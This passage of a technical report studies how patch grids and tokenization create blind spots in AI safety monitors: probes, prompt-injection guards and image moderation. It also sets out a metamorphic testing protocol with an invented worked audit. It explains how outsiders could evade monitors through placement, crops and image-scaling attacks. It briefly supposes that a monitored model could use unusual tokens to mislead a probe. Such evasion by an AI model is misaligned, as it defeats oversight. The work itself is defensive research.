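Sahoo and colleagues describe a disturbance of 0.02 as a turn of about one degree, which would make probes look extraordinarily fragile. That figure is right when the disturbance is a single vector of length 0.02. But their main alternative adds random noise of typical size 0.02 to every entry of the vector. With 896 entries, the total noise has a length of about

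0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.60,

which turns a vector of length 1 by about 31 degrees. The entries of such a vector have a typical size of only 1/√896, or 0.033, so the noise is more than half as large as the entries themselves. It is not surprising that a classifier fails under those conditions.

In the one-degree version, Sahoo and colleagues add the same vector, 0.02·v, to every item, which changes each linear score from w·z + b to w·z + b + 0.02·(w·v). The last term is the same for all items, so their order stays the same, apart from a slight effect of scaling the vectors back to length 1. The measure that reportedly collapsed depends only on that order, so a constant shift should not reduce it to chance, although it can push many items across a fixed threshold.

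Real edits also seem to harm detection less than the simulated noise does. In four example messages from David and colleagues, typing errors rotated the final activation by 31 to 46 degrees, but across their full test the probe still ranked a malicious message above a harmless one with a probability above 0.99. The comparison is rough because the tasks and classifiers differ. Typing errors may mostly move activations in directions that the probe ignores, whereas random noise moves them in every direction.

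Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their disturbances may not resemble real model updates and that they don't know how large real changes are. Their advice to test a probe on labelled examples after every update is still sensible. The experiment does not show that a tiny change in activations, such as one caused by splitting a word differently, would make a safety probe useless.

### Guard classifiers and their tokenizers

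Published studies, including *TokenBreak* (2025), have found that guard classifiers are sensitive to where text is split into tokens. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 Model Card* describes two small guards that detect jailbreaks and prompt injections. It lists among the changes from the first version a modified tokenizer, which Meta says is meant to resist attempts to manipulate how text is split.

Meta considered the problem serious enough to change its guard's tokenizer. In Meta's English test, the larger new guard detected 97.5% of attacks at a 1% false alarm rate, up from 21.2% for the first version, which had the same number of parameters. Meta attributes the improvement to a new training objective that penalizes overconfident scores on harmless prompts. The model card gives no results for the new guard with the old tokenizer, so the tokenizer's contribution is unknown. Meta also warns that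 attackers may develop new methods aimed at the guard.

Prompt Guard 2 processes at most 512 tokens at a time, so Meta advises developers to split longer prompts into segments and scan them in parallel. Cutting every 512 tokens divides the text a second time, after tokenization, much as a patch grid divides an image. Adding a paragraph at the start of a document shifts every later cut relative to the words, so a harmful passage might fall within one segment in one version and across two in another.

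Developers can reduce this risk by overlapping the segments. If each segment repeats the last L tokens of the previous one, every passage of up to L tokens appears whole in at least one segment. With L = 128, each segment starts 384 tokens after the previous one instead of 512, so a long document needs about a third more segments. Overlap doesn't guarantee detection, because the surrounding text in each segment still varies. Meta's model card does not report how splitting affects detection.

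### The missing tests of image moderation

No published test appears to isolate how small crops, shifts or resizing affect an image-moderation classifier. Researchers have measured these effects on models that name objects and answer questions, and have tested moderation classifiers against other changes.

*UnsafeBench* (2024) tested seven open image-safety classifiers against random noise and noise computed to cause mistakes. Classifiers built on vision-language models were the most robust, and those adapted from large pretrained models generally did better than smaller ones trained from scratch. Most of the seven were less robust on AI-generated images than on real photographs. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) also used computed noise to test detectors of sexually explicit images that rely on an image encoder's output. *Old Tricks,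 New Models* (2026) found that common image transformations let some harmful images pass commercial moderation services.

A classifier could pass a strict test with computed noise and still have a grid blind spot, because such tests usually allow each pixel to change only slightly. Moving a picture by one pixel can turn a black pixel white wherever there is a sharp edge, even though a person would hardly notice the change. A classifier trained on randomly cropped images may have the opposite weakness, handling shifts well but failing under carefully computed noise.

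Several of the classifiers in *UnsafeBench* use CLIP, so results for similar encoders give some idea of what to expect. Shifman and Weiss found that the worst one-pixel shift changed OpenCLIP's label for about 15% of photographs. That figure may not hold for moderation, because OpenCLIP was choosing among 1,000 categories, many of them similar. A moderation classifier that makes a single yes-or-no decision has only one boundary that a shift could push an image across, but a strict limit on false alarms may leave many harmful images close to it.

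## From accidental misses to deliberate evasion

Someone who wants to get harmful content past a monitor can choose where to place it, so the average failure rates measured so far may understate the risk.

### What an outsider controls

Users of a chatbot service can't run the kind of search over segmentations that made Steger and colleagues' model fail on almost every letter puzzle, because the service tokenizes whatever they type. Someone who runs an open model can, but they can also switch the monitor off. A service that accepts token lists from customers is more exposed, unless it converts the lists back to text and tokenizes that text again.

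The monitored model picks its own tokens, so one trying to avoid detection could in principle mislead a probe by spelling words in unusual pieces. But chat models generally write canonical tokens, so unusual pieces would stand out, and software can easily check for them.

Outsiders have more freedom with images, but the service resizes each picture by a rule they may not know. Keeping that rule secret is weak protection. Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020) found in *Adversarial Preprocessing* that an outsider attacking the resizing step needs to know only the resizing algorithm and the final size. Common imaging libraries offer only a handful of algorithms, and many well-known networks have published input sizes. Some companies also document their preprocessing, as Anthropic does for Claude.

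Outsiders rarely see a monitor's scores. At most, a user learns whether a request went through, and a refusal may come from the model rather than the monitor. In Anthropic's two-stage system, a user can't tell whether the first-stage probe missed an exchange or flagged it and the second stage cleared it. Without feedback, an attacker has to guess at a placement, and the chance of success is the average miss rate.

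An outsider who gets yes-or-no feedback can keep trying, but each failed attempt may raise a flag. If each attempt independently has a 3% chance of getting through, the first success takes 33 attempts on average. Suspending accounts after five flags reduces the chance of success to 14% per account.

If the pipeline never varies, the same file gets the same score every time, so whoever finds a version that passes can reuse it or share it. A service could make the score vary by shifting each picture by a secret random amount before cutting it into patches. The chance of a miss would then be roughly the average over all grid phases, wherever the outsider put the content, and some repeated attempts would still succeed. Alternatively, the service could average the monitor's scores over several fixed phases, as Ercan does for models that label every pixel. The verdict would stay repeatable, but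 one bad phase would cause a miss only if it pulled the average below the threshold.

### The arithmetic of choosing a placement

Suppose a monitor misses an item at each placement with probability p, independently of the other placements. If an outsider can choose among k placements, the chance that at least one of them fails is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If a monitor misses each placement of an item independently with probability p = 3%, the chance that it misses at least one is 11.5% for four placements and 99.96% for the 256 whole-pixel offsets of a 16-pixel patch grid. Under this independence assumption, even a small average miss rate would mean that the monitor misses almost every item in at least one placement.

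Real failures are far from independent, as DINOv2's labels showed for one-pixel shifts. The table uses Shifman and Weiss's results to extend that comparison to larger shifts. It counts diagonal shifts, as their proof does, although they don't state how many shifts their experiment used.

| Largest shift (pixels) | Possible shifts | Label changes under a random shift (%) | Some shift changes the label, if independent (%) | Some shift changes the label, measured (%) |
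|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 2.4 | 18 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 48 | 3.3 | 80 | 11.5 |
| 5 | 120 | 3.8 | 99 | 13.7 |
| 9 | 360 | 4.1 | 100 | 15.8 |

If the one-pixel test used only horizontal and vertical shifts, the prediction for four independent shifts would be 9%, still above the measured 6.5%.

The number of independent shifts that would produce the measured rate is ln(1 − q)/ln(1 − p), where q is the measured share in the last column. This is 2.8 for one-pixel shifts and 4.1 for shifts of up to nine pixels, so having 360 shifts to choose from helps about as much as having four independent ones.

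Among photographs with at least one failing shift of up to nine pixels, an average of 26% of the shifts fail (4.1 divided by 15.8). Someone with such a photograph might need only a few attempts to find one, and an accidental crop could easily have the same effect. For the other 84% of photographs, no shift in this range fails.

This protects a monitor better against someone who needs to get one particular picture through than against someone who can choose from many. If a monitor behaved like DINOv2's labels, there would be an 82% chance that at least one of ten unrelated pictures had a failing shift. The outsider would still have to find out which picture and which shift.

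It also matters whether the same placements fail for different items. Suppose two monitors each miss 3% of randomly placed items, but one misses different items at different phases, with no pattern, while the other misses every item at the same eight of the 256 phases. A test with random shifts would give them the same score, but an outsider who learned one of the second monitor's eight phases could hide any item by placing it there. The traffic-light detector's blind band was closer to this second case. Shifman and Weiss report totals that don't show which shifts failed, so we can't tell from them whether DINOv2 fails at the same shifts for different images.

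### Resizing as a sampling problem

Software resizes an image before dividing it into patches, and attacks on this step are the clearest example of an outsider exploiting sampling. Earlier researchers had shown that someone can make a picture that looks like one thing at full size and another when shrunk. Quiring and colleagues worked out why this is possible and how to prevent it.

To compute each pixel of the smaller picture, the software takes a weighted average of the original pixels inside a small window, then moves the window along by a fixed step. The step β is the ratio of the old width to the new one. If the window's width σ is smaller than β, the software skips some pixels entirely. For equal ratios in both directions, the share of pixels that affect the result is at most

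σ²/β².

When software shrinks a picture to a quarter of its width and height with a window one pixel wide, it samples only one pixel in every 16. An attacker who changes those pixels can control what the network receives, while a person still mostly sees the other 15. Quiring and colleagues call this "targeted aliasing" because the attack puts fine detail exactly where the software samples the picture.

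In the versions Quiring and colleagues examined, OpenCV and TensorFlow used fixed-width windows for several common algorithms, so most pixels in a large picture had no effect on the scaled image. Pillow widened its windows in proportion to the shrinkage for all algorithms except the simplest. All three libraries also offered area scaling, which gives every pixel in a block equal weight. Quiring and colleagues recommend it wherever the slight blurring does no harm.

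They developed a filter for software that has to keep a vulnerable algorithm. It replaces each pixel the algorithm will sample with the median of the surrounding pixels that won't be sampled. The filter restored the network's original prediction for at least 99.6% of manipulated images and preserved it for about 99% of ordinary images. It blocked all the existing attacks they tested. When they designed new attacks specifically against it, those attacks needed plainly visible changes to succeed.

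Later researchers have qualified this success. *Decamouflage* (2020) argues that the defences can degrade image quality and don't fit easily with existing resizing software, and proposes detecting manipulated pictures instead. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (2021) reports that attackers can get around the defences by combining the weakness in resizing with ordinary adversarial noise. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) is the first systematic study of detection methods, which look for traces of manipulation in a picture's frequencies or pixels.

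A monitor could still be exposed if it shrinks pictures differently from the model it protects, because the two might then receive different pictures. But the same mechanism doesn't apply to patches. Patch embedding uses filters 16 pixels wide and moves them 16 pixels at a time, so σ equals β and no pixel is skipped. An attacker therefore can't control the network's input by changing only a few sampled pixels. A learned filter may still give some patterns very little weight, but an attacker would have to know the filters to exploit that.

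### Does aliasing make networks easier to fool?

Networks also sample inside their own layers. If the resulting aliasing helps adversarial noise work, sampling would matter for deliberate attacks in general, not just for shifts.

Grabinski, Keuper and Keuper (2022), in *Aliasing and adversarial robust generalization of CNNs*, looked for a link between aliasing and adversarial robustness in convolutional networks. They measured aliasing by comparing each downsampled feature map with a version downsampled after removing the frequencies above the Nyquist limit. Across published versions of one network, more aliasing went with lower accuracy under attack, with correlations ranging from −0.77 to −0.97 depending on the layer.

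Much of this correlation comes from the difference between two groups. Networks with ordinary training had the most aliasing and got everything wrong under attack. Networks with adversarial training, or training on images with computed noise, had less aliasing and were much more robust. The correlation is weaker within the second group. In tests of another network, a version with an aliasing score of 4.0 had 46.7% accuracy under attack, while one with a score of 6.3 had 56.4%.

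Timing provides further evidence of a link between aliasing and vulnerability to attacks. A form of adversarial training that needs little compute sometimes collapses partway through, and accuracy against stronger attacks falls to zero. Aliasing rises sharply at about the same moment. Grabinski and colleagues could use this rise as a signal to stop training, but the timing doesn't show whether aliasing causes the collapse or results from it. They only hypothesize that aliasing causes vulnerability.

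To test whether aliasing is a cause, researchers have to remove it and see what changes. In *FrequencyLowCut Pooling*, Grabinski, Jung and colleagues (2022) removed it by deleting the high frequencies before each downsampling step. With ordinary training, accuracy under very weak noise rose only from 7.2% to 10.0%. With a form of adversarial training that takes little compute, accuracy under much stronger noise rose from 0.2% to 38.4%, because the training no longer collapsed. Alias-free sampling made adversarial training work better but gave little protection by itself.

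A refined version of the method gave similarly small gains with ordinary training. Grabinski, Keuper and Keuper (2023), in *Fix your downsampling ASAP!*, tested it in four networks. Accuracy under a multi-step attack rose by about two to three points in three of them and fell by almost one point in the fourth.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba (2022), in *Aliasing is a Driver of Adversarial Attacks*, made more extensive changes and found a larger effect. The table shows the accuracy of one of their networks on tiny pictures. Weak noise changes each pixel by at most 2 of 255 brightness levels, and strong noise by at most 8.

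| Network | No noise | Weak noise | Strong noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.6 | 11.7 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary, with blurred input | 90.8 | 29.7 | 0.0 |
| Anti-aliased throughout | 87.4 | 61.7 | 5.7 |
| Adversarial training | 83.6 | 74.7 | 42.1 |

This is better evidence of causation than a correlation, at least for weak noise. But the anti-aliased network also had a modified ReLU that lets at least 60% of the values through, which changes much more than the sampling. Experiments that changed only the downsampling produced small gains, which suggests that the other changes account for much of the improvement.

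Caro, Ju and colleagues (2024) offer a rival explanation for why adversarial noise often consists of fine detail. In *Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels causes an implicit bias*, they attribute it to two basic properties of convolution, which are that it uses the same filter everywhere and that the filter is small. If they are right, networks could be sensitive to fine noise even without aliasing.

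Making a network shift-invariant can make it easier to fool. *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge and colleagues, 2021) proves this for a task with two images, a white dot and a black dot on grey. A linear classifier that knows where the dot will be can use that pixel's full difference in brightness. If it has to give the same answer wherever the dot is, it must weight all d pixels equally, so it can use only the total brightness, which a single dot hardly affects. The gap between the two classes shrinks from 2 to 2/√d, or about 0.009 for a 224 by 224 image, so tiny changes spread over the whole picture can reverse the classifier's answer.

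Singla and colleagues also found that convolutional networks were less robust than fully connected ones on small pictures of digits and clothing, and that reducing the convolutional networks' shift invariance made them more robust. On larger photographs, they compared architectures that also differ in many other ways, so shift invariance may not explain those results. A developer who repairs a grid blind spot should therefore check that the repair hasn't made the monitor more sensitive to noise.

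Nearly all these experiments used convolutional networks, which typically halve the resolution at each step, so they provide little evidence about transformers that cut an image into patches in one large step. Comparing Michaeli and Soudry's alias-free transformer with the original it was based on would be a more direct test.

### How much the grid adds to the risk

A sceptic can argue that attackers have little reason to study the patch grid because they already have stronger tools. In the correlation study by Grabinski and colleagues, computed noise reduced an ordinary network's accuracy from 93% to zero. By comparison, the worst shift of up to nine pixels changed DINOv2's label for only 16% of photographs. For text, Kramár and colleagues' probe missed 42% of harmful requests that another model had rewritten as parts of a story, and rewriting a request requires no knowledge of tokens.

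The main reply is that grid effects need no optimization. Computing noise takes access to the model's internals or, as *Decamouflage* notes, observing its output many times. Noise computed on one model sometimes fools another, which weakens this reply. Cropping a screenshot or resizing a picture changes the grid phase without any such computation. If a thousand people upload differently cropped copies of the same harmful picture and the monitor misses 3% of them, about 30 get through. People tend to share the copies that remain online, so a growing share of the copies in circulation would be ones the monitor misses, even though nobody set out to evade it.

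How much risk this adds depends on the attacker's access. Someone with a copy of the monitor can test every placement in private, but they can also compute noise that evades it, so the grid adds little. Someone who gets no feedback can't search for a good placement, so their chance of success is just the average miss rate. The grid matters most when an outsider can see whether content got through and can try repeatedly, but can't compute noise that works. Even that person may find it easier to change the content.

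### Evasive content must still work

Content that gets past a monitor does harm only if it still works on its target, a person or a model. Quiring and colleagues set a similar requirement in their tests of image resizing, counting an attack as successful only if the network recognized the hidden picture and people didn't notice it. With two of Pillow's common resizing algorithms, the network recognized the hidden picture in at least 87% of cases, but the 36 people in the study always noticed it too, so the attack failed.

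For pictures meant for people, this requirement offers almost no protection against small shifts, because a person can read a sign just as well when it has moved five pixels. Typing errors also rarely change the meaning of a message. David and colleagues' final-token probe missed 14.6% of malicious messages with errors, and in a separate check the model still understood the request in 94.6% of cases. If the probe's misses were independent of whether the model understood the request, about 13.8% of the messages would both evade the probe and keep their meaning.

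The requirement can matter more when the target model splits the picture into the same patch grid as the monitor. Suppose a monitor misses small print at 3% of placements. If the target model fails to read the print at exactly those placements, an attacker can use none of the misses. If the target also fails at 3% of placements, but independently of the monitor, an attacker can use 97% of the misses. Independent failures are more likely when the monitor is a guard classifier with its own patch grid.

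## How to test a monitor for grid blind spots

Developers can test their own monitors far more precisely than outsiders can, because they know how their software resizes images, see the raw scores, and can often feed tokens to the model directly. The hard part is separating the effect of the grid from the effects of other things that change with it, which are position and border in images and spelling in text.

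### A precedent in software testing

Metamorphic testing, which dates from 1998, is a method for testing programs when correct answers are unknown or too expensive to collect. The tester starts with a source input, changes it in a specified way to make a follow-up input, and reports a failure if the two outputs aren't related as they should be (Terragni, 2026, *From Untestable to Testable*). When the change is a small shift in a monitor's input, the monitor's verdict must stay the same.

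Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *MTTM*, applied this method to text moderation. They altered toxic messages as real users do, then checked whether the software still flagged them. For each of three commercial products, the most effective kind of change got between about half and 84% of messages past the software. *An Image is Worth a Thousand Toxic Words* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to text inside images, and *Metamorphic Testing for Audio Content Moderation Software* (2025) extended it to sound. For the image study, annotators found 240 toxic images that users seemed to have altered to evade moderation. Only two of these (0.8%) involved cropping. This suggests that few users were exploiting placement at the time, although annotators might not recognize a small crop as deliberate.

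Metamorphic tests can produce false failures when a change alters the meaning. Terragni's group ran about 560,000 tests on three language models, checked 937 of the apparent failures by hand, and found that about 62% were real. Small shifts and re-segmentation are much less likely to cause false failures, because a person sees the same picture or reads the same words.

In *MTTM*, Wang and colleagues used only messages that the software flagged in their original form. This makes sense for finding evasions, but it would distort a grid test, because the original version would have a detection rate of 100% by construction and no other version could score higher. A test that compares placements should keep all the harmful items, including those the monitor misses in their original form.

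### Moving an image and nothing else

Resizing changes the size of any shift, so the team first has to convert pixels in the original image into pixels on the patch grid. Hu and colleagues show that when software resizes an image from L pixels wide to S, each P-pixel patch covers P × L/S pixels of the original.

Making the test images at the final size avoids this conversion, because the resizing step then leaves them unchanged. The team should save them in a lossless format, since JPEG compression has its own grid of eight-pixel blocks. It should later repeat the test with ordinary uploads, to include any blurring and fractional shifts from the full pipeline.

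To keep the border constant, the team can place each item on a larger plain canvas, with margins wide enough for every shift. All versions then contain the same pixels in different places. Images with plain margins may differ from those the monitor was trained on, so the team should also check its main findings with realistic crops like those Shifman and Weiss used.

The main test compares shifting the content by a whole patch, which keeps its alignment with the patch grid, with shifting it by half a patch, which changes that alignment. Suppose a monitor with 16-pixel patches has a detection rate of 92% at the starting position, 87% after an eight-pixel shift and 92% after a 16-pixel shift. A gradual effect of position can't explain the dip, because the eight-pixel placement lies between the other two. For models that merge patches or group them into windows, the full shift has to match the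 spacing of the coarsest grid.

To measure how often verdicts change for reasons unrelated to the grid, testers can also change the brightness slightly without moving anything and, separately, submit the same file twice. The repeat submission is useful because Hu and colleagues found that commercial models' outputs can vary even at temperature 0, a setting meant to remove randomness. The table shows what usually happens to a miss under each change.

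| Cause of the miss | Whole-patch shift | Half-patch shift | Slight brightness change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid phase | Remains | Often disappears | Usually remains |
| Position in the frame | May disappear | May disappear | Usually remains |
| Score just below the threshold | May disappear | May disappear | May disappear |
| Unfamiliar content | Remains | Remains | Remains |

Ercan's four half-patch phases make a good first test because they are as far apart as possible. They can still miss a narrow blind spot, even though averaging over eight phases scored exactly the same as averaging over four in Ercan's street-scene experiment. If a monitor is blind at eight of the 256 whole-pixel phases, a random sample of 16 phases misses all eight 59% of the time, and a sample of 64 misses them 10% of the time.

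The larger sample should include some half-pixel shifts, because testing only whole-pixel shifts would miss weaknesses like the one Michaeli and Soudry found in adaptive sampling.

### Changing characters, tokens or both

For text, the team can vary two factors separately: whether the characters change and whether the token boundaries change.

| | Same token boundaries | Different token boundaries |
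|---|---|---|
| Same characters | The original text (text access is enough) | The same text re-cut (needs token-level access) |
| Different characters | An edit that replaces a token but moves no boundary (text access is enough) | An edit that also moves boundaries (text access is enough) |

Comparing the two cells in the top row isolates the effect of segmentation. A team without token-level access can run only the other three cells, and still needs a copy of the tokenizer to sort its edits into the right columns. The bottom row gives weaker evidence, because an edit that splits a word may also make the word harder to recognize. Matching the edits by type, size and location reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

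Re-cut text usually has more tokens, so the team should compare segmentations of similar length, as Ghosh and Jyothi did. For a probe that reads the final token, the team should also record how far each change is from the end, since David and colleagues found that the effect of a typing error mostly fades within about ten tokens. To check the test software, the team should decode the re-cut tokens, encode the result, and confirm that the score exactly matches the original.

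A failure on re-cut text matters in service mainly for activation probes, because a guard classifier that receives text re-encodes it.

### What to measure

The team should set one threshold using harmless items spread over all the placements, and keep it fixed. This takes many harmless items. With 1,000, a measured false alarm rate of 1% is based on only ten false alarms, and the true rate could easily be anywhere between 0.4% and 1.6%. With 10,000, the range narrows to between 0.8% and 1.2%.

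The simplest measure is the flip rate, the share of verdicts that differ from the verdict at the original placement. It counts changes in both directions, so many verdicts can flip while the detection rate stays the same. The team therefore also needs the detection rate and false alarm rate at each phase. If both fall, the phase is lowering all the scores. If only the detection rate falls, the monitor is worse at telling harmful items from harmless ones at that phase.

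Worst-phase detection is the lowest detection rate at any single phase. It shows whether one placement could hide many different items, whereas worst-case robustness uses each item's own worst phase.

Phase variance is the variance of an item's raw score across phases, averaged over items. It can reveal instability before any verdict changes.

For a probe, the team should record, for each item, the angle between the old activation h and the new activation h′, the change in raw score w·(h′ − h), and whether the verdict changed. The raw score is more informative than the probability because a fall from 6 to 4 lowers the probability only from 0.998 to 0.982 but takes the item a third of the way to a threshold at zero.

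### Comparing phases on the same items

Since every item appears at every phase, the team can compare each item with itself. McNemar's test does this for yes-or-no outcomes. Let b be the number of items flagged only at the first phase and c the number flagged only at the second. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) gives the statistic as

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c).

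Items with the same verdict at both phases don't enter the formula, because they carry no information about the difference. If the phases are equally good, the statistic exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time. When b + c is small, the team can instead calculate how often b and c would be at least this unequal if a fair coin toss decided the direction of each change. The software library described in *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) switches to this exact test when fewer than 25 items changed.

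Pairing makes the comparison more precise because items that are hard at one phase tend to be hard at another. If 5% of items change their verdict between two phases, a test on about 1,000 items has an 80% chance of detecting a drop of two percentage points. Detecting a drop of one point with the same probability takes about 3,900 items.

These figures assume the items are independent. A thousand images at 256 phases give 256,000 verdicts but only a thousand independent images, and fewer if many are copies of the same screenshot. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating standard errors with related items grouped together. On one reading test with several questions per passage, this made the standard error three times as large.

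### Why the worst phase looks bad by chance

Testing more phases makes a monitor look worse, even if it has no blind spot. Suppose a monitor misses 10% of items at every phase, independently. The detection rates measured on 1,000 items will still vary slightly between phases. On average, the lowest rate will be about 89.0% among four phases, 88.3% among 16 and 87.3% among 256.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, studied this problem in comparisons of a model's accuracy across groups of people. They show that common summaries, such as the gap between the best and worst groups, exaggerate the true differences. For the variance between groups, they subtract the part expected from noise:

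corrected variance = observed variance − average squared standard error.

This formula assumes that each group contains different people. A grid test uses the same items at every phase, so the phases share much of the noise, and the shared part doesn't contribute to the differences between them. Subtracting the full amount would remove some real variation.

Shuffling avoids this problem. Software randomly reassigns each item's verdicts among the phases, then finds the lowest detection rate at any phase, just as the team did with the original verdicts. Repeating this thousands of times shows how low the worst phase would fall if phase had no effect. Each item keeps its number of misses, so hard items stay hard.

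If b of w random shuffles give a result at least as extreme as the real one, *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives the p-value as (b + 1)/(w + 1). With 9,999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0001. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) points out that many software packages leave out the added 1s and can report a p-value of zero, which understates the role of chance.

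If the team runs a separate McNemar test for each phase, it should use Holm's correction. With m tests, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/m, the next below 0.05/(m − 1), and so on. The team stops at the first p-value that isn't below its threshold.

Neither method gives an unbiased estimate of how bad the worst phase is. The team chose that phase because its measured rate was low, and the rate was probably low partly by luck. The team should therefore name the suspect phase before testing it again on new items.

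### Testing for periodic dips

A finer test slides the items across the canvas one pixel at a time and records the detection rate at each offset. If the patch grid causes misses, the rate should dip once per patch width. People easily see patterns in a jagged line, so Hu and colleagues used a permutation test to check whether the accuracy of models that counted grid cells dipped at regular intervals.

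For a candidate period T, they divided the accuracies into those at cell widths that are multiples of T and all the others. They then computed

t(T) = (ȳ₀ − ȳ₁) / √(s₀²/n₀ + s₁²/n₁),

where ȳ₀, s₀² and n₀ are the mean, variance and number of accuracies at multiples of T, and ȳ₁, s₁² and n₁ are the same for the rest. A very negative value indicates dips at multiples of T. To get a p-value, they shuffled the accuracies among the cell widths and counted how often the result was at least as negative. For Claude 3.7, the strongest of the 20 candidate periods was 14 pixels. A period of 21 was also significant, because every second multiple of 21 is also a multiple of 14. A team should therefore compare several periods before it concludes that the dips match its patch width.

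For a sliding test, the permutation test needs to search every phase in each shuffle, because the dips may occur at any phase and not only at multiples of the patch width. Suppose a sweep covers 48 offsets with 16-pixel patches, and the three lowest detection rates are 16 pixels apart. If the rates were in random order, the chance of this happening at one phase named in advance would be 1 in 17,296. But the team would have noticed the pattern at any of the 16 phases, so the relevant chance is 16 in 17,296, or 1 in 1,081.

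The team can also test for grid effects by changing the scale. If they double the size of the original image and the pipeline shrinks it to the same final size as before, the dips should be twice as far apart, measured in pixels of the enlarged image. Dips whose spacing stays the same must have another cause.

### A worked audit

A miss counts as a grid blind spot if it meets three conditions. It recurs on new items with unrelated content. It depends on the grid phase when position and border are controlled, or on the segmentation when the characters stay the same. It disappears when the monitor averages its scores over several placements or segmentations.

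The numbers in this example are invented. A team tests an image guard classifier that uses 16-pixel patches on 1,000 harmful images from different sources, each placed on a plain canvas. At its threshold, the classifier flags 1% of 10,000 harmless images. In the table, "lost" counts images flagged at the starting point but missed at the new placement, and "gained" counts the reverse.

| Shift right and down (pixels) | Flagged | Lost | Gained | χ² |
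|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 920 | – | – | – |
| 8, 0 | 917 | 21 | 18 | 0.10 |
| 0, 8 | 914 | 25 | 19 | 0.57 |
| 8, 8 | 874 | 63 | 17 | 25.3 |
| 16, 16 | 918 | 14 | 12 | 0.04 |
| 24, 24 | 877 | 61 | 18 | 22.3 |

The first four rows are the half-patch phases. Only the shift of eight pixels in both directions lowers detection clearly, by 4.6 percentage points. For this phase,

χ² = (|63 − 17| − 1)² / (63 + 17) = 2,025 / 80 = 25.3,

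which would occur by chance about once in two million tests. This easily passes Holm's correction for three comparisons. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 2.9 to 6.3 points. If the team had ignored the pairing, it would have been wider, at 1.9 to 7.3.

The last two rows are controls. Shifting the image by a whole patch in both directions restores detection, and shifting it another half patch lowers detection again, so the misses depend on phase, not position. After a slight change in brightness, the monitor misses 15 images it had caught and catches 13 it had missed, so borderline scores can't explain the drop. The false alarm rate at the suspect phase is 0.9%, close to the usual 1%, so the phase isn't simply lowering all the scores.

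If the team had kept only the 920 images flagged at the starting point, the two harmless half-patch shifts would have appeared to lose 2.3% and 2.7% of them. In the full test, each shift changes the detection rate by less than one percentage point, because newly flagged images nearly offset those no longer flagged.

The team then collects 1,000 new harmful images and tests only the suspect phase. The monitor flags 915 images at the starting point and 880 at the suspect phase. It flags 55 only at the starting point and 20 only at the suspect phase. This gives χ² = 15.4, which would occur by chance about once in 11,000 tests. The drop is now 3.5 points instead of 4.6, as expected if luck had exaggerated the first estimate.

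The team had decided in advance to analyze images with writing separately. Among the 400 with writing, 41 are lost and eight gained, a drop of 8.3 points. Among the other 600, 14 are lost and 12 gained. The problem therefore affects images with writing much more than other images, and the overall figure understates its effect on them.

Finally, the team averages the monitor's scores over the four half-patch phases and resets the threshold to keep false alarms at 1%. The monitor now detects 91.4% of images that start at the suspect phase. Averaging is guaranteed to make detection somewhat more consistent, because images that start at any of the four phases get nearly the same set of views. But it could have made detection equally poor at all four, so the return to the normal level is the useful finding. The monitor also detects 91.1% of images that start four pixels off, at a phase outside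 the original four.

Averaging four runs might improve detection even if the grid had no effect. To check this, the team averages over four whole-patch shifts, which all have the suspect phase. Detection stays at 88.2%. The monitor therefore has a grid blind spot for images that contain writing.

### Choosing a fix

The right fix depends on which comparison shows the drop.

| Result | Suitable fix |
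|---|---|
| Detection falls at certain phases and phase averaging restores it | Average over phases, or retrain with images at random phases |
| Detection falls in certain parts of the frame, whatever the phase | Train on varied positions, or remove the position component from the features |
| Re-cutting the same characters lowers detection | Decode and re-encode the text; for a probe, train on varied segmentations |
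| Only edits to the characters lower detection | Train on typing errors, or move the point where the probe reads |
| The monitor misses the items at every placement | Add similar items to the training data |
| Activations move but verdicts don't change | No immediate fix, but retest if the threshold changes |

In the worked example, averaging would work immediately but would require about four times as much computation per check, while retraining would add none. In *MTTM*, Wang and colleagues added 300 failed test cases to a model's training data, and its error rates on altered messages fell from between 12% and 81% to at most 5.9%. Accuracy on ordinary messages hardly changed, from 91.5% to 91.2%. But the new tests used the same kinds of alteration as the training data, so a team that retrains on shifted images should keep some phases out of training and test on them to check whether the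 improvement carries over.

The final check should also use items that played no part in choosing the fix. *Detecting and Mitigating Group Bias in Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2026) explains, in a different setting, that the remaining bias looks smaller than it is when analysts use the same estimate to choose the size of a correction and to judge its success. A team that tried several fixes and reported the best result on its original images would have the same problem.

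Terragni recommends rerunning metamorphic tests whenever the model, the prompt or the conditions of use change, and watching for a rise in failures. For grid blind spots, the team should also rerun them after a change to the resizing software, the image size limit, the image encoder or the tokenizer. Any of these changes can move the blind phases without affecting average accuracy. An outsider could use the detailed results to place content where the monitor would miss it, so the team should keep the list of blind phases private and publish only totals.
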